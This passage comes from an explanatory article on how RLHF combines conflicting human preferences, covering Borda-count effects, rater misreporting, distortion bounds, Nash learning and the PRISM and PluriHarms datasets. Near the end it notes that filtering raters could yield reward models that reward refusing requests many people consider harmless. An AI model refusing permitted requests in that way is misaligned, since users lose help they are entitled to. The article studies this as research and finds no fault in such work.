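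It is debatable whether A should come first, since 40 raters rank it last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over those that divide people. That may suit a question about how to explain a maths problem, but it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The ranking is harder to defend on these grounds in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own three-option example. There, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. B gets the highest reward, even though A has by far the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B, and a majority prefers A to each alternative.

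### Differences between RLHF and an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how far results about voting apply to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the theory usually assumes that every voter can rank all of them. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each rater sees only a few, and only a few raters see each one. A reward model must also score responses that nobody has rated, often for prompts that nobody has seen, whereas an election only has to choose a winner from the listed candidates.

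The Borda theorem avoids this difficulty by treating each prompt separately. Under its assumptions, a shortage of cooking prompts would not affect how responses to any cooking prompt are ranked, as long as each prompt had unlimited comparisons. Real reward models generalize across prompts, so the mix of prompts can also affect the ranking.

Suppose a crude reward model can learn only whether shorter responses are better. Raters prefer the shorter response 80% of the time on programming prompts and 40% of the time on everything else. If programming makes up 30% of the data, roughly its share on Arena, raters choose the shorter response 52% of the time overall, so the reward model favours short responses to every prompt. If programming makes up 4.2%, its share on ChatGPT, raters choose the shorter response 42% of the time, and the model favours long responses instead. Real reward models can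 learn that programming prompts are different, which would solve the problem in this case. However, they cannot learn differences between raters on a single prompt in this way unless they receive some information about the rater.

When a reward model applies what it learns about one response to others, it can contradict even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. For some sets of responses and raters, such a model scores one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so a large number of other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one. This can't happen with a fully flexible model, which ranks responses by Borda count, because the Borda count always respects unanimity. The result proves that the failure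 is possible, but not how often it occurs in large reward models.

Dai and Fleisig also draw attention to the prompts, which developers often pick by hand. Little of voting theory addresses this choice, since the candidates in an election are normally given in advance. Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model has to generalize: from rated to unrated responses, from the dataset's prompts to new ones, and from the raters to everyone else. The Borda theorem describes how raters' preferences combine when none of this generalization is needed.

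### Incentives to misreport preferences

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, the 60 want A, but honest choices give B the highest reward. If 21 of the 60 claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 59.5%, just below A's 60%. These 21 raters only have to misreport their preference between B and C, the two responses they like less than A.

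Some methods designed for raters with different preferences have the same weakness. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied two methods that fit a reward for each rater or group and then combine them. Neither is strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

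Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the worst-case average utility of any strategyproof method with k raters is at most 1/k of the best possible. They build on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. They also propose a median-based method that nearly removes the incentive to misreport preferences, but it needs extra assumptions and good data from every rater.

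Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting matters less in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring function instead of a single winner. They cite a study of a simpler learning task in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to have a substantial effect. That threshold is more reassuring for a dataset with thousands of raters than for InstructGPT, where 10% of the roughly 40 contractors is four people. An incentive to vote strategically doesn't show that raters do so, and a contractor paid by the task has little obvious reason to care which response wins. Voters on a public site who favour a particular company's models may have more reason to care.

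### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to help detect hidden context, which can distort a reward. The method gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. One version predicts the distribution's mean and variance, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both estimate the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B as the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

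The method learns the spread from many comparisons. If half of raters love a response and half hate it, it wins about half the time against both strong and weak responses. A response that everyone considers average loses to strong responses and beats weak ones. The method can therefore give the two responses similar averages but very different spreads.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested this on made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice its number for half of people and zero for the rest. An option at 0.9 has a higher average utility than one at 0.79 but a lower Borda count (0.50 against 0.89). An ordinary reward model learned scores close to the Borda counts, as the theorem predicts. The distributional version correctly gave the divisive options a wide spread of scores.

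The larger test used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets receives no information about which standard a rater applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the prompt and response could explain, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower figure means hidden context has more influence.

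| Training data | Average-and-variance version | Ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without labels showing which standard applied. However, the figures can be interpreted only by comparison with others from the same version. A result of 0.53 means mixed standards in one column and a single standard in the other, so a developer could not tell from the number alone whether an unfamiliar dataset contained a hidden mixture. In the same experiment, judging responses by the low end of their predicted range made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses to prompts written to get around safety training.

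Siththaranjan and colleagues had to alter the data to get a clear test. In the original dataset, the prompt usually revealed whether responses were being judged by helpfulness or harmlessness, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models learned to judge harmful requests by harmlessness and ordinary ones by helpfulness. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The experiment shows that the method can find a conflict the researchers introduced, but it is weaker evidence about how much hidden context there was in the data Anthropic collected.

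Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors of judgement as hidden context, so a wide spread can mean that a response is hard to judge, that raters followed different instructions or that they want different things. The spread also doesn't show which raters favoured which response. In the college example, a wide spread for aid information could warn the developer to investigate, but the developer would need information about the raters to find out that low-income students were the ones who wanted it.

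## Mathematical results on how much users lose

In the college example, a policy that follows the raters' choices gives customers an average utility of 0.08, while the best policy would give them 0.20, which is 2.5 times as much. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations of users. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best policy, and one with a distortion of 2 can leave users with half the average utility they could have had.

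### A separate choice curve for each user

Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and, as in the noisy version of the college example, a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

Here β, the multiplier from that example, measures how reliably users choose the option with higher utility. It is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty in policy training. Users choose almost at random if β is close to 0, while even tiny differences in utility determine their choices if it is very large. Utilities can differ between users in any way, but β is the same for everyone.

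Gölz and colleagues call the person described by RLHF's single fit to everyone's choices a "mythical user". They prove that if each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited users. The limit is about 2.5 when β is 5. Their formulas also give a range for the worst case of RLHF without a penalty for distance from the starting model.

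| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Distortion of RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Nobody has established which row describes real raters. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick the worst possible response over the best one in 1% of comparisons, which implies a β of about 4.6 and a limit of 2.34. Most comparisons are between responses closer in utility than these. With β at 5, a user picks the better of two responses only 73% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.2.

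### Why strong preferences disappear

The limit arises because the choice curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With β at 5, a utility gap of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to about 51.2%. A gap of 1 is 100 times larger but raises the chance to only 99.3%, an increase about 39 times as large. About 39 people with the tiny preference therefore cancel out one person with the strong preference on the other side, even though their utility gaps add up to only 0.39 and that person's is 1. Dividing 1 by 0.39 gives the limit of about 2.5.

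The proof uses a population with this imbalance. Suppose 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits 50/50. A has an average utility of 0.025 and each other response has 0.0098, but the data would look the same if any other response took A's place. A method can therefore only guess which response is best, and with hundreds of responses it will almost always guess wrong. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem disappears only if the curve is a straight line, so that a gap a hundred times larger shifts the choice a hundred times as far.

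The example also shows that a ratio can be a poor measure of how much users lose. Users lose only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because hardly anybody in this population cares much about any of the responses. A fall from 0.9 to 0.36 would have almost the same ratio and be far more serious. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, which can't be inferred from users' choices. Rescaling the utilities in the college example to the range from 0.5 to 1 and doubling β leaves every user's choices unchanged, but the averages become 0.60 and 0.54 and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.11.

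More information from each person can help. In the population above, anyone who strongly favours A will repeatedly choose it over the alternatives, and a developer who links each person's choices could notice this pattern. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of rater types. A developer could then maximise average utility or a more egalitarian goal. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong a preference is. However, a second comparison from the same rater doesn't help a method that ignores who made each comparison. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other one, however many comparisons each user provides. RLHF and the main alternative they study are both such methods.

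### Nash learning from human feedback

That alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts what share of raters would choose the first. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and the raters' preferences decide the winner. In practice, developers approach this equilibrium through self-play, training the policy against earlier versions of itself.

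In the earlier example with 60 and 40 raters, response A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. A model trained using Nash learning without a penalty would therefore always produce A, although the Borda count ranks B first. Majorities can also form a cycle, as when two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model would then produce each response a third of the time. Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however close it is.

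Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. The trained policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. With β at 5, the choice curve can shrink a strong preference relative to a weak one by a factor of at most 2.53. A policy with less than 1/2.53 of the best average utility would therefore win fewer than half its comparisons against the best policy. RLHF only finds the response that does best against a typical opponent, so the same argument needs two steps. Each step can lose a factor of 2.53, which gives the upper figure of 6.42 in the table.

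Nash learning matches the limit, but it does not avoid the loss. With only two responses, it follows the majority, as RLHF does. When β is slightly above 5, most choices in the college example favour the other content, so Nash learning picks it and loses a factor of 2.5. The guarantee at that point is about 2.55, so this simple and rather plausible example is close to the worst case.

The guarantee holds for any starting model, any limit on how far the policy may move and any way of sampling pairs, but it assumes enough data about every pair. If two responses each make up 1% of the sampled responses, only about two comparisons in 10,000 will be between them. RLHF ranks such a pair by comparing the responses' scores, which it learns from the rest of the data. This requires less data but can produce the wrong ranking.

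### Comparisons dominated by a response the model rarely writes

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to its starting model. The following example from their construction uses β = 5.

| Response | Utility to 97% of users | Utility to 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
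| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Suppose that response C is 200 times as common in the comparison data as either A or B, but that the starting model almost never writes C and writes A and B about equally often. The reward model then learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. B wins 3.6% of these comparisons and A wins 3.2%, so B gets a slightly higher reward. The policy can't move far enough from the starting model to write C often, so it shifts from A to B. Users get less than a sixth of the average utility that A would have given them. In a direct comparison, 71% of choices favour A over B, and Nash learning would use that figure.

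When β is 10, a similar population can lose a factor of 500, but only if C is tens of thousands of times as common in the data as A or B.

The loss has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently from one source. This happens when a developer always compares a new model's response with an old model's. Arena does something similar by deliberately showing new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena's ranking comes from the same Bradley–Terry fit, so the top model could in principle be much less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list. They don't show that this has happened.

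### Comparisons drawn from the starting model

Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF does when the comparison data contain the same mix of responses as the starting model's output. In 2026, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, gave a much more favourable answer, proving that RLHF's distortion is then at most a constant times β, which is the best possible growth rate. When the two mixes differ, distortion in what the paper calls a representative regime grows like β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model.

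The two papers agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions. The earlier paper allows any mismatch between the data and the starting model, while the reply expresses the loss in terms of that mismatch. The reply also studies a version of RLHF that clips rewards, cutting off extreme values, and analyzes different penalty strengths separately. Both papers judge the result by average utility and allow for disagreement among users.

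In the example with A, B and C, the loss depends heavily on the size of the mismatch. Suppose the policy may move just far enough to replace every B with an A. If the starting model writes C once in a million responses, RLHF uses nearly all of that movement to write C more often, since C has by far the highest reward, but the loss is only a factor of about 1.3. For RLHF to push A down to 5% of responses, the starting model would have to write C about once in 10^90 responses. The exponential result is correct, but in this example it requires a response that raters see constantly and the starting model has practically no chance of writing.

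The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". Extreme ratios may be more common for long texts than that suggests, because a model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each word. If two models differ by 10% on each word of a 200-word response, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of about 190 million, which has a natural logarithm of about 19. The models may still write many responses that users would consider equivalent, so B could exaggerate the difference that matters to users. Nobody seems to have measured B for a real preference dataset.

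Even when the data match the starting model, ordinary RLHF is not as good as Nash learning. The lower bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF's distortion still applies, and for large β it is about twice Nash learning's distortion. The reply does give a theoretical reason to keep collecting comparisons on the current model's own responses, which Lambert recommends on other grounds. A developer who trains on public votes about other companies' models has less protection from distortion. None of this concerns whether the prompts are representative, because the earlier paper analyses one prompt at a time.

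### Which combinations of preferences have a definite answer

Instead of maximizing average utility, a developer might prefer to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, such as the average, is the only combination that ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits people's choices.

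Choices reveal only the differences between a group's rewards, so they don't determine which response is better for the worst-off group. Suppose one group's rewards are 2 for response X and 1 for response Y, and another group's are 0 for X and 3 for Y. The lowest reward is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so Y looks fairer. Adding 5 to both of the second group's rewards doesn't change any choices, but the lowest reward is now 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X looks fairer. Y has the higher average reward in both cases.

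Despite this result, a developer can still try to help the worst-off group after deciding where each group's scale starts, for example by counting the starting model's responses as zero. Choosing that starting point requires an ethical judgement about what counts as an equal position, which can't be made from comparisons alone. The result also doesn't let a developer find the average from anonymous choices, since that still requires each group's reward differences.

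The same paper examines how much extra information would help. If each choice comes with a second choice by the same person, a developer can partly correct DPO for disagreement, even without knowing who the person is. If every type of user judges every pair, a training objective exists that finds the best policy given enough data. But it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and the paper proves that no objective of this kind can use the rest. Training separate reward models avoids this limit but takes more resources.

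The paper also applies its argument to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. It treats the four answers as competing responses and estimates rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward ranks "not at all likely" first. The Borda count ranks the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite. A moderate change in how often each answer comes up for comparison changed the Borda winner. The paper chose this question as an illustration, and a survey answer is not much like a chatbot's response. But the rewards reflect real disagreement, and the paper found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

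### Averages that hide a group's losses

Even a distortion of 1 would not protect minorities. A policy worth 0.6 to 90% of users and nothing to the other 10% has an average utility of 0.54, so it ranks above a policy worth 0.5 to everyone. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is necessary but not sufficient when users differ.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that Nash learning's guarantee applies to the whole population, not to groups within it. Their method serves different mixes of responses to different groups, which may overlap, and gives each group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to write, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences,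 the old limit still applies.

The researchers tested this on 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. They then measured each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, against the best single mix of coffees for that group.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
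|---|---|
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised the population's average utility compared with ignoring people's preferences and serving the coffees equally often. But it lowered the utility of several groups, including the worst-off one.

The losses were nevertheless small. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, which corresponds to an infinite β, and in that case the theory sets no upper limit on distortion. With β at 4, the theory guarantees each group a distortion of at most 2.07 under the new method, given enough data, but Brodkey and colleagues measured 1.09 for the worst-off group. Worst-case results can be much too pessimistic about a particular population. The same may not be true of a chatbot, since people who get the wrong medical advice may lose more than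 people who dislike a coffee. The researchers also chose the groups by judgement, after looking at part of the data, and they did not test RLHF itself.

### The claimed cost of representing everyone

*Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues that representing a global population is computationally out of reach. It describes a trilemma in which no version of RLHF can be representative, computationally feasible and robust at once. According to the paper, developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples but would need 10 million to 100 million for global representation. It also cites *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) for an impossibility result about single rewards.

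The paper's definition of representativeness does not require so many. Under that definition, the average value people place on a policy must be close to the reward model's estimate, and the paper's target is an error below 0.01. By a standard result in statistics, about 38,000 randomly chosen people who each rated the policy from 0 to 1 would give an average that accurate with 99.9% probability. The number is the same for a country of ten million as for a world of eight billion. The difficulty would be recruiting a random sample of humanity. The definition is also too weak, because a policy that everyone dislikes would count as representative if the reward model correctly estimated how much they disliked it.

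The number of operations grows exponentially because of the demand for robustness. In the paper's formula, it is proportional to 2 to the power of d, where d is the number of dimensions of context. With 50 dimensions, that factor is about 10^15. Such a large number makes sense if nothing learned in one combination of circumstances carries over to another, so that each needs its own data. Reward models are useful because some of what they learn does carry over. Imperfect generalization is a real problem, but the formula assumes no generalization at all. Sahoo and colleagues suggest testing against perhaps 100 realistic scenarios, which would avoid the exponential growth.

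The paper's description of current practice is also inaccurate for the two best-documented projects. Anthropic's roughly 162,000 comparisons are well above the paper's stated range, but most came from about 20 people, not the thousand or so that the paper describes as typical. The paper calls raters predominantly Western, but the largest nationalities in InstructGPT's small survey were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Both projects collected many comparisons from very few people, and collecting a hundred times as many from the same people would not have made the data more representative.

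Brodkey and colleagues' bounds give a more useful idea of how many comparisons are needed. For a given accuracy, the number grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Reaching that accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons as reaching it for the population as a whole, unless the developer recruits extra members of that group. These figures are for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. The number needed for a real assistant depends on how well preferences on one prompt predict preferences on another, which only experiments can measure.

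## Surveys that link preferences to the people who hold them

Most preference datasets contain little or no information about who made each choice, so they can't show whether people with different backgrounds want different things. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and values, and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A code links every rating to the participant's survey answers.

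### How PRISM collected its ratings

The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and took part in November and December 2023. In Britain and the United States, the researchers recruited samples that roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that no region would dominate. The sample is far more varied than InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, but it is still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English.

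Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes a response good, whereas OpenAI had written detailed instructions for its contractors.

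A slider records how much better a participant finds one response than another, which a simple choice mostly hides. But different people's scores aren't on a common scale. One participant's 80 may express the same satisfaction as another's 60, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

### Whether different people ask different things

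The researchers used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, and 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics. They then estimated how much each personal characteristic changed the chance of raising each topic, controlling for which of the three kinds of conversation it was. Of the resulting coefficients, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

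Background affects what people ask, but a prompt usually reveals little about the person who wrote it. Kirk and colleagues looked at small clusters of very similar prompts, and in 84% of the clusters, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically diverse as a random draw of participants. One cluster, about whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious people. People who asked nearly the same question still differed in which responses they preferred.

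Religious and non-religious people often ask the same question, so a reward model has to score the responses the same way for both groups. If the groups asked different questions, the model could use the prompts to adapt to each group, as it could with the two standards in Anthropic's 2022 data.

The instructions strongly affected what people discussed. Of the 22 topics, all but climate change were significantly linked to the type of conversation the participant had chosen. Abortion and Israel–Palestine came up mainly in conversations about controversies, while recipes and travel came up when people could ask about anything. By design, about two-thirds of the conversations concerned values or controversies, which are rare among Arena's prompts. PRISM is therefore well suited to finding disagreement, but it can't show how often people disagree when they use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

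### Whether different people prefer different models

Kirk and colleagues next ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations, divided evenly among the three kinds. The ranking itself is out of date, because the models are from 2023 and include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. It is still useful to know how much the ranking changed when the researchers varied the people or the prompts.

PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than among all participants. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the kind of conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

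Some of the differences in rankings between regions are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, the results were so noisy that none of the top ten models clearly stood out. A group of similar size from one region would produce an unusual ranking fairly often even if its tastes matched everyone else's. Most regions also included participants from only a few countries, so a result for "Africa" or "Asia" may mainly reflect one or two countries.

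The comparison with Arena is more reliable. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to early Arena data and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. They suggest that the subjects of the prompts, the participants or their incentives may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that the researchers told every model to respond in 50 words or fewer. The models often exceeded this limit, averaging 89 words, but the instruction would still have disadvantaged a model whose strength was long, detailed answers.

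The way models handled sensitive questions may be part of the explanation. Participants gave lower scores to responses that refused to engage, and somewhat lower scores to those containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". They gave higher scores to longer responses and to those that ended with a question. But together, all the features the researchers tested, including formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

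### Letting a small group choose for everyone

The last experiment in PRISM tested what happens when a few people choose a model that everybody has to use. The researchers drew a panel of participants and found the model with the panel's highest average rating. They then measured how well that model suited a wider population, using its average rating and how often people rated it highest among the responses to their opening prompt. They repeated this many times for panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people drawn from the whole British or American sample. They also drew panels of 100 with only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

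Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the United States, panels of 100 men also chose worse models for the population than panels of 100 drawn from everyone. These results support recruiting more raters and avoiding one-sided groups.

More surprisingly, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that the whole American sample rated higher, on average, than the models chosen by representative panels of the same size. Non-white people, however, were worse off with the white panels' choices.

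A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose white people are 75% of the population and rate model X 5 points above model Y on average, while everyone else rates Y 3 points above X on average. The population's average rating is then 3 points higher for X. Suppose also that individuals vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points in the gap between their ratings of X and Y.

| Panel | Average advantage of X in that group | Chance that the panel picks X |
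|---|---|---|
| 100 white people | 5 points | 95% |
| 100 representative people | 3 points | 84% |
| 1,000 representative people | 3 points | 99.9% |

The white panel picks X more reliably because its members favour X by a wider margin, so random variation is less likely to reverse the result. Picking X more often raises the average rating across the population but lowers it among non-white people. The large representative panel is even worse for non-white people than the white panel. In this example, the small representative panel helps them only because it sometimes fails to find the model with the highest average rating. The real results may have other causes, but the example shows why better sampling alone can't protect a minority when everyone has to use the model with the highest average rating.

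Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three other models picked at random, compared with the 25% expected if participants chose at random. The probability would be lower against all 20 rivals. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

The 45% figure alone doesn't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Even if everyone had identical tastes, no model would always come first if one wrote better recipes and another gave better career advice. A single assistant that combined their strengths could please everyone. Some ratings would also vary by chance. The figure therefore combines differences between people with differences between prompts and responses. Separating these differences would require different people to rate the same responses,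 ideally more than once.

### Choices that may not be settled preferences

All three case studies treat a rating as evidence of what the participant wants. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, challenges this assumption using PRISM data and draws on decades of research into opinion surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Later work found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

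Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects something more stable.

| Test | What the rater sees | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item again later | No underlying preference |
| Wording | The same request in different words | A preference formed on the spot |
| Order | The same two responses in reverse order | Careless rating |
| Related items | Several items about the same value | No coherent view, or an unsettled one |

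A developer could then leave out answers that don't reflect a preference, ask better questions where people form preferences on the spot, and keep stable disagreements for methods that serve different users differently. The tests can miss differences in how raters interpret the same word. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass.

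Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once, although PRISM wasn't designed for these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

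These proportions don't show how common such problems are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on their judgement. They based it partly on whether the prompt gave people anything to have a preference about, so they unsurprisingly put all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk in the "no preference" category. A rater whose score changed may still have had a preference. PRISM displayed several responses together, so someone could reasonably score a plain greeting lower beside a warmer one than beside a broken one.

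Their other evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The participants did not see any responses to the prompts. An AI model wrote the prompts, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered the same except for wording. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. That difference is hard to explain as a considered opinion, and simple carelessness is a less likely explanation because the participants had passed attention checks.

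At least one pair of supposedly equivalent prompts, however, differed in substance. One prompt asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asked for detailed steps and gave no such assurance. For a pair about self-injury, the researchers expected a stated wish to avoid harm to lower the rating. By the same reasoning, a person could sensibly rate the two security prompts differently.

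### What filtering out inconsistent raters removes

Ghafouri and colleagues examined what happens when developers remove inconsistent raters. Few prompts in PluriHarms have a reworded twin, so they instead grouped prompts by theme, such as crime or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the person rated all prompts on a theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that their ratings varied as much within a theme as across random prompts.

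The more consistent half of raters, by this measure, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five people, labelling a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 reversals, or 11% of all 150 prompts, so the higher figure must come from a smaller set of prompts or a different way of counting. Either percentage would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because PluriHarms has an unusually large share of borderline prompts, whose labels are the easiest to reverse.

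A more basic problem is that the measure can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose two people rate six prompts about crime and four harmless ones. The first gives every crime prompt 90 and every harmless prompt 0, for a ratio of 0. The second gives the three serious crime prompts 90, the three mild ones 10 and the harmless ones 0. The second person's ratio is about 1.1, which counts as no more consistent than random grouping, even if they would give the same ratings next week. Their average harm rating is also lower, at 30 against 54. At least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore be an artifact of the measure.

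Filtering in this way could remove a point of view without removing any demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, ethnicity, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 raters. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, but the traits they measured explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. The filter would therefore probably not have removed most liberals or most men. But it would have made the remaining panel noticeably stricter, and a reward model trained on that panel's judgements might reward refusing requests that many of the excluded people considered harmless.

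The study had only 97 raters, all in the United States, so it could also have missed effects on small groups. In an international pool, people who are less fluent in English may more often fail a test based on subtle changes of wording. A developer who uses such a filter should check whose ratings it removes and whether it changes the average judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce better reward models.

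Repeating some questions would be a safer way to check raters, because a person with unusual but settled views would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge any individual. They estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the cost. Developers would also get the repeated choices that Saravanan and colleagues showed they need to tell lasting disagreement from wavering.

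Other results from PluriHarms suggest that many ratings do contain stable information about individuals. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning whether a person favors the high or low end of the scale, which wouldn't change how they rank the prompts. Still, past ratings could not have helped in this way if most people had answered at random.

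### How much of what people want is shared

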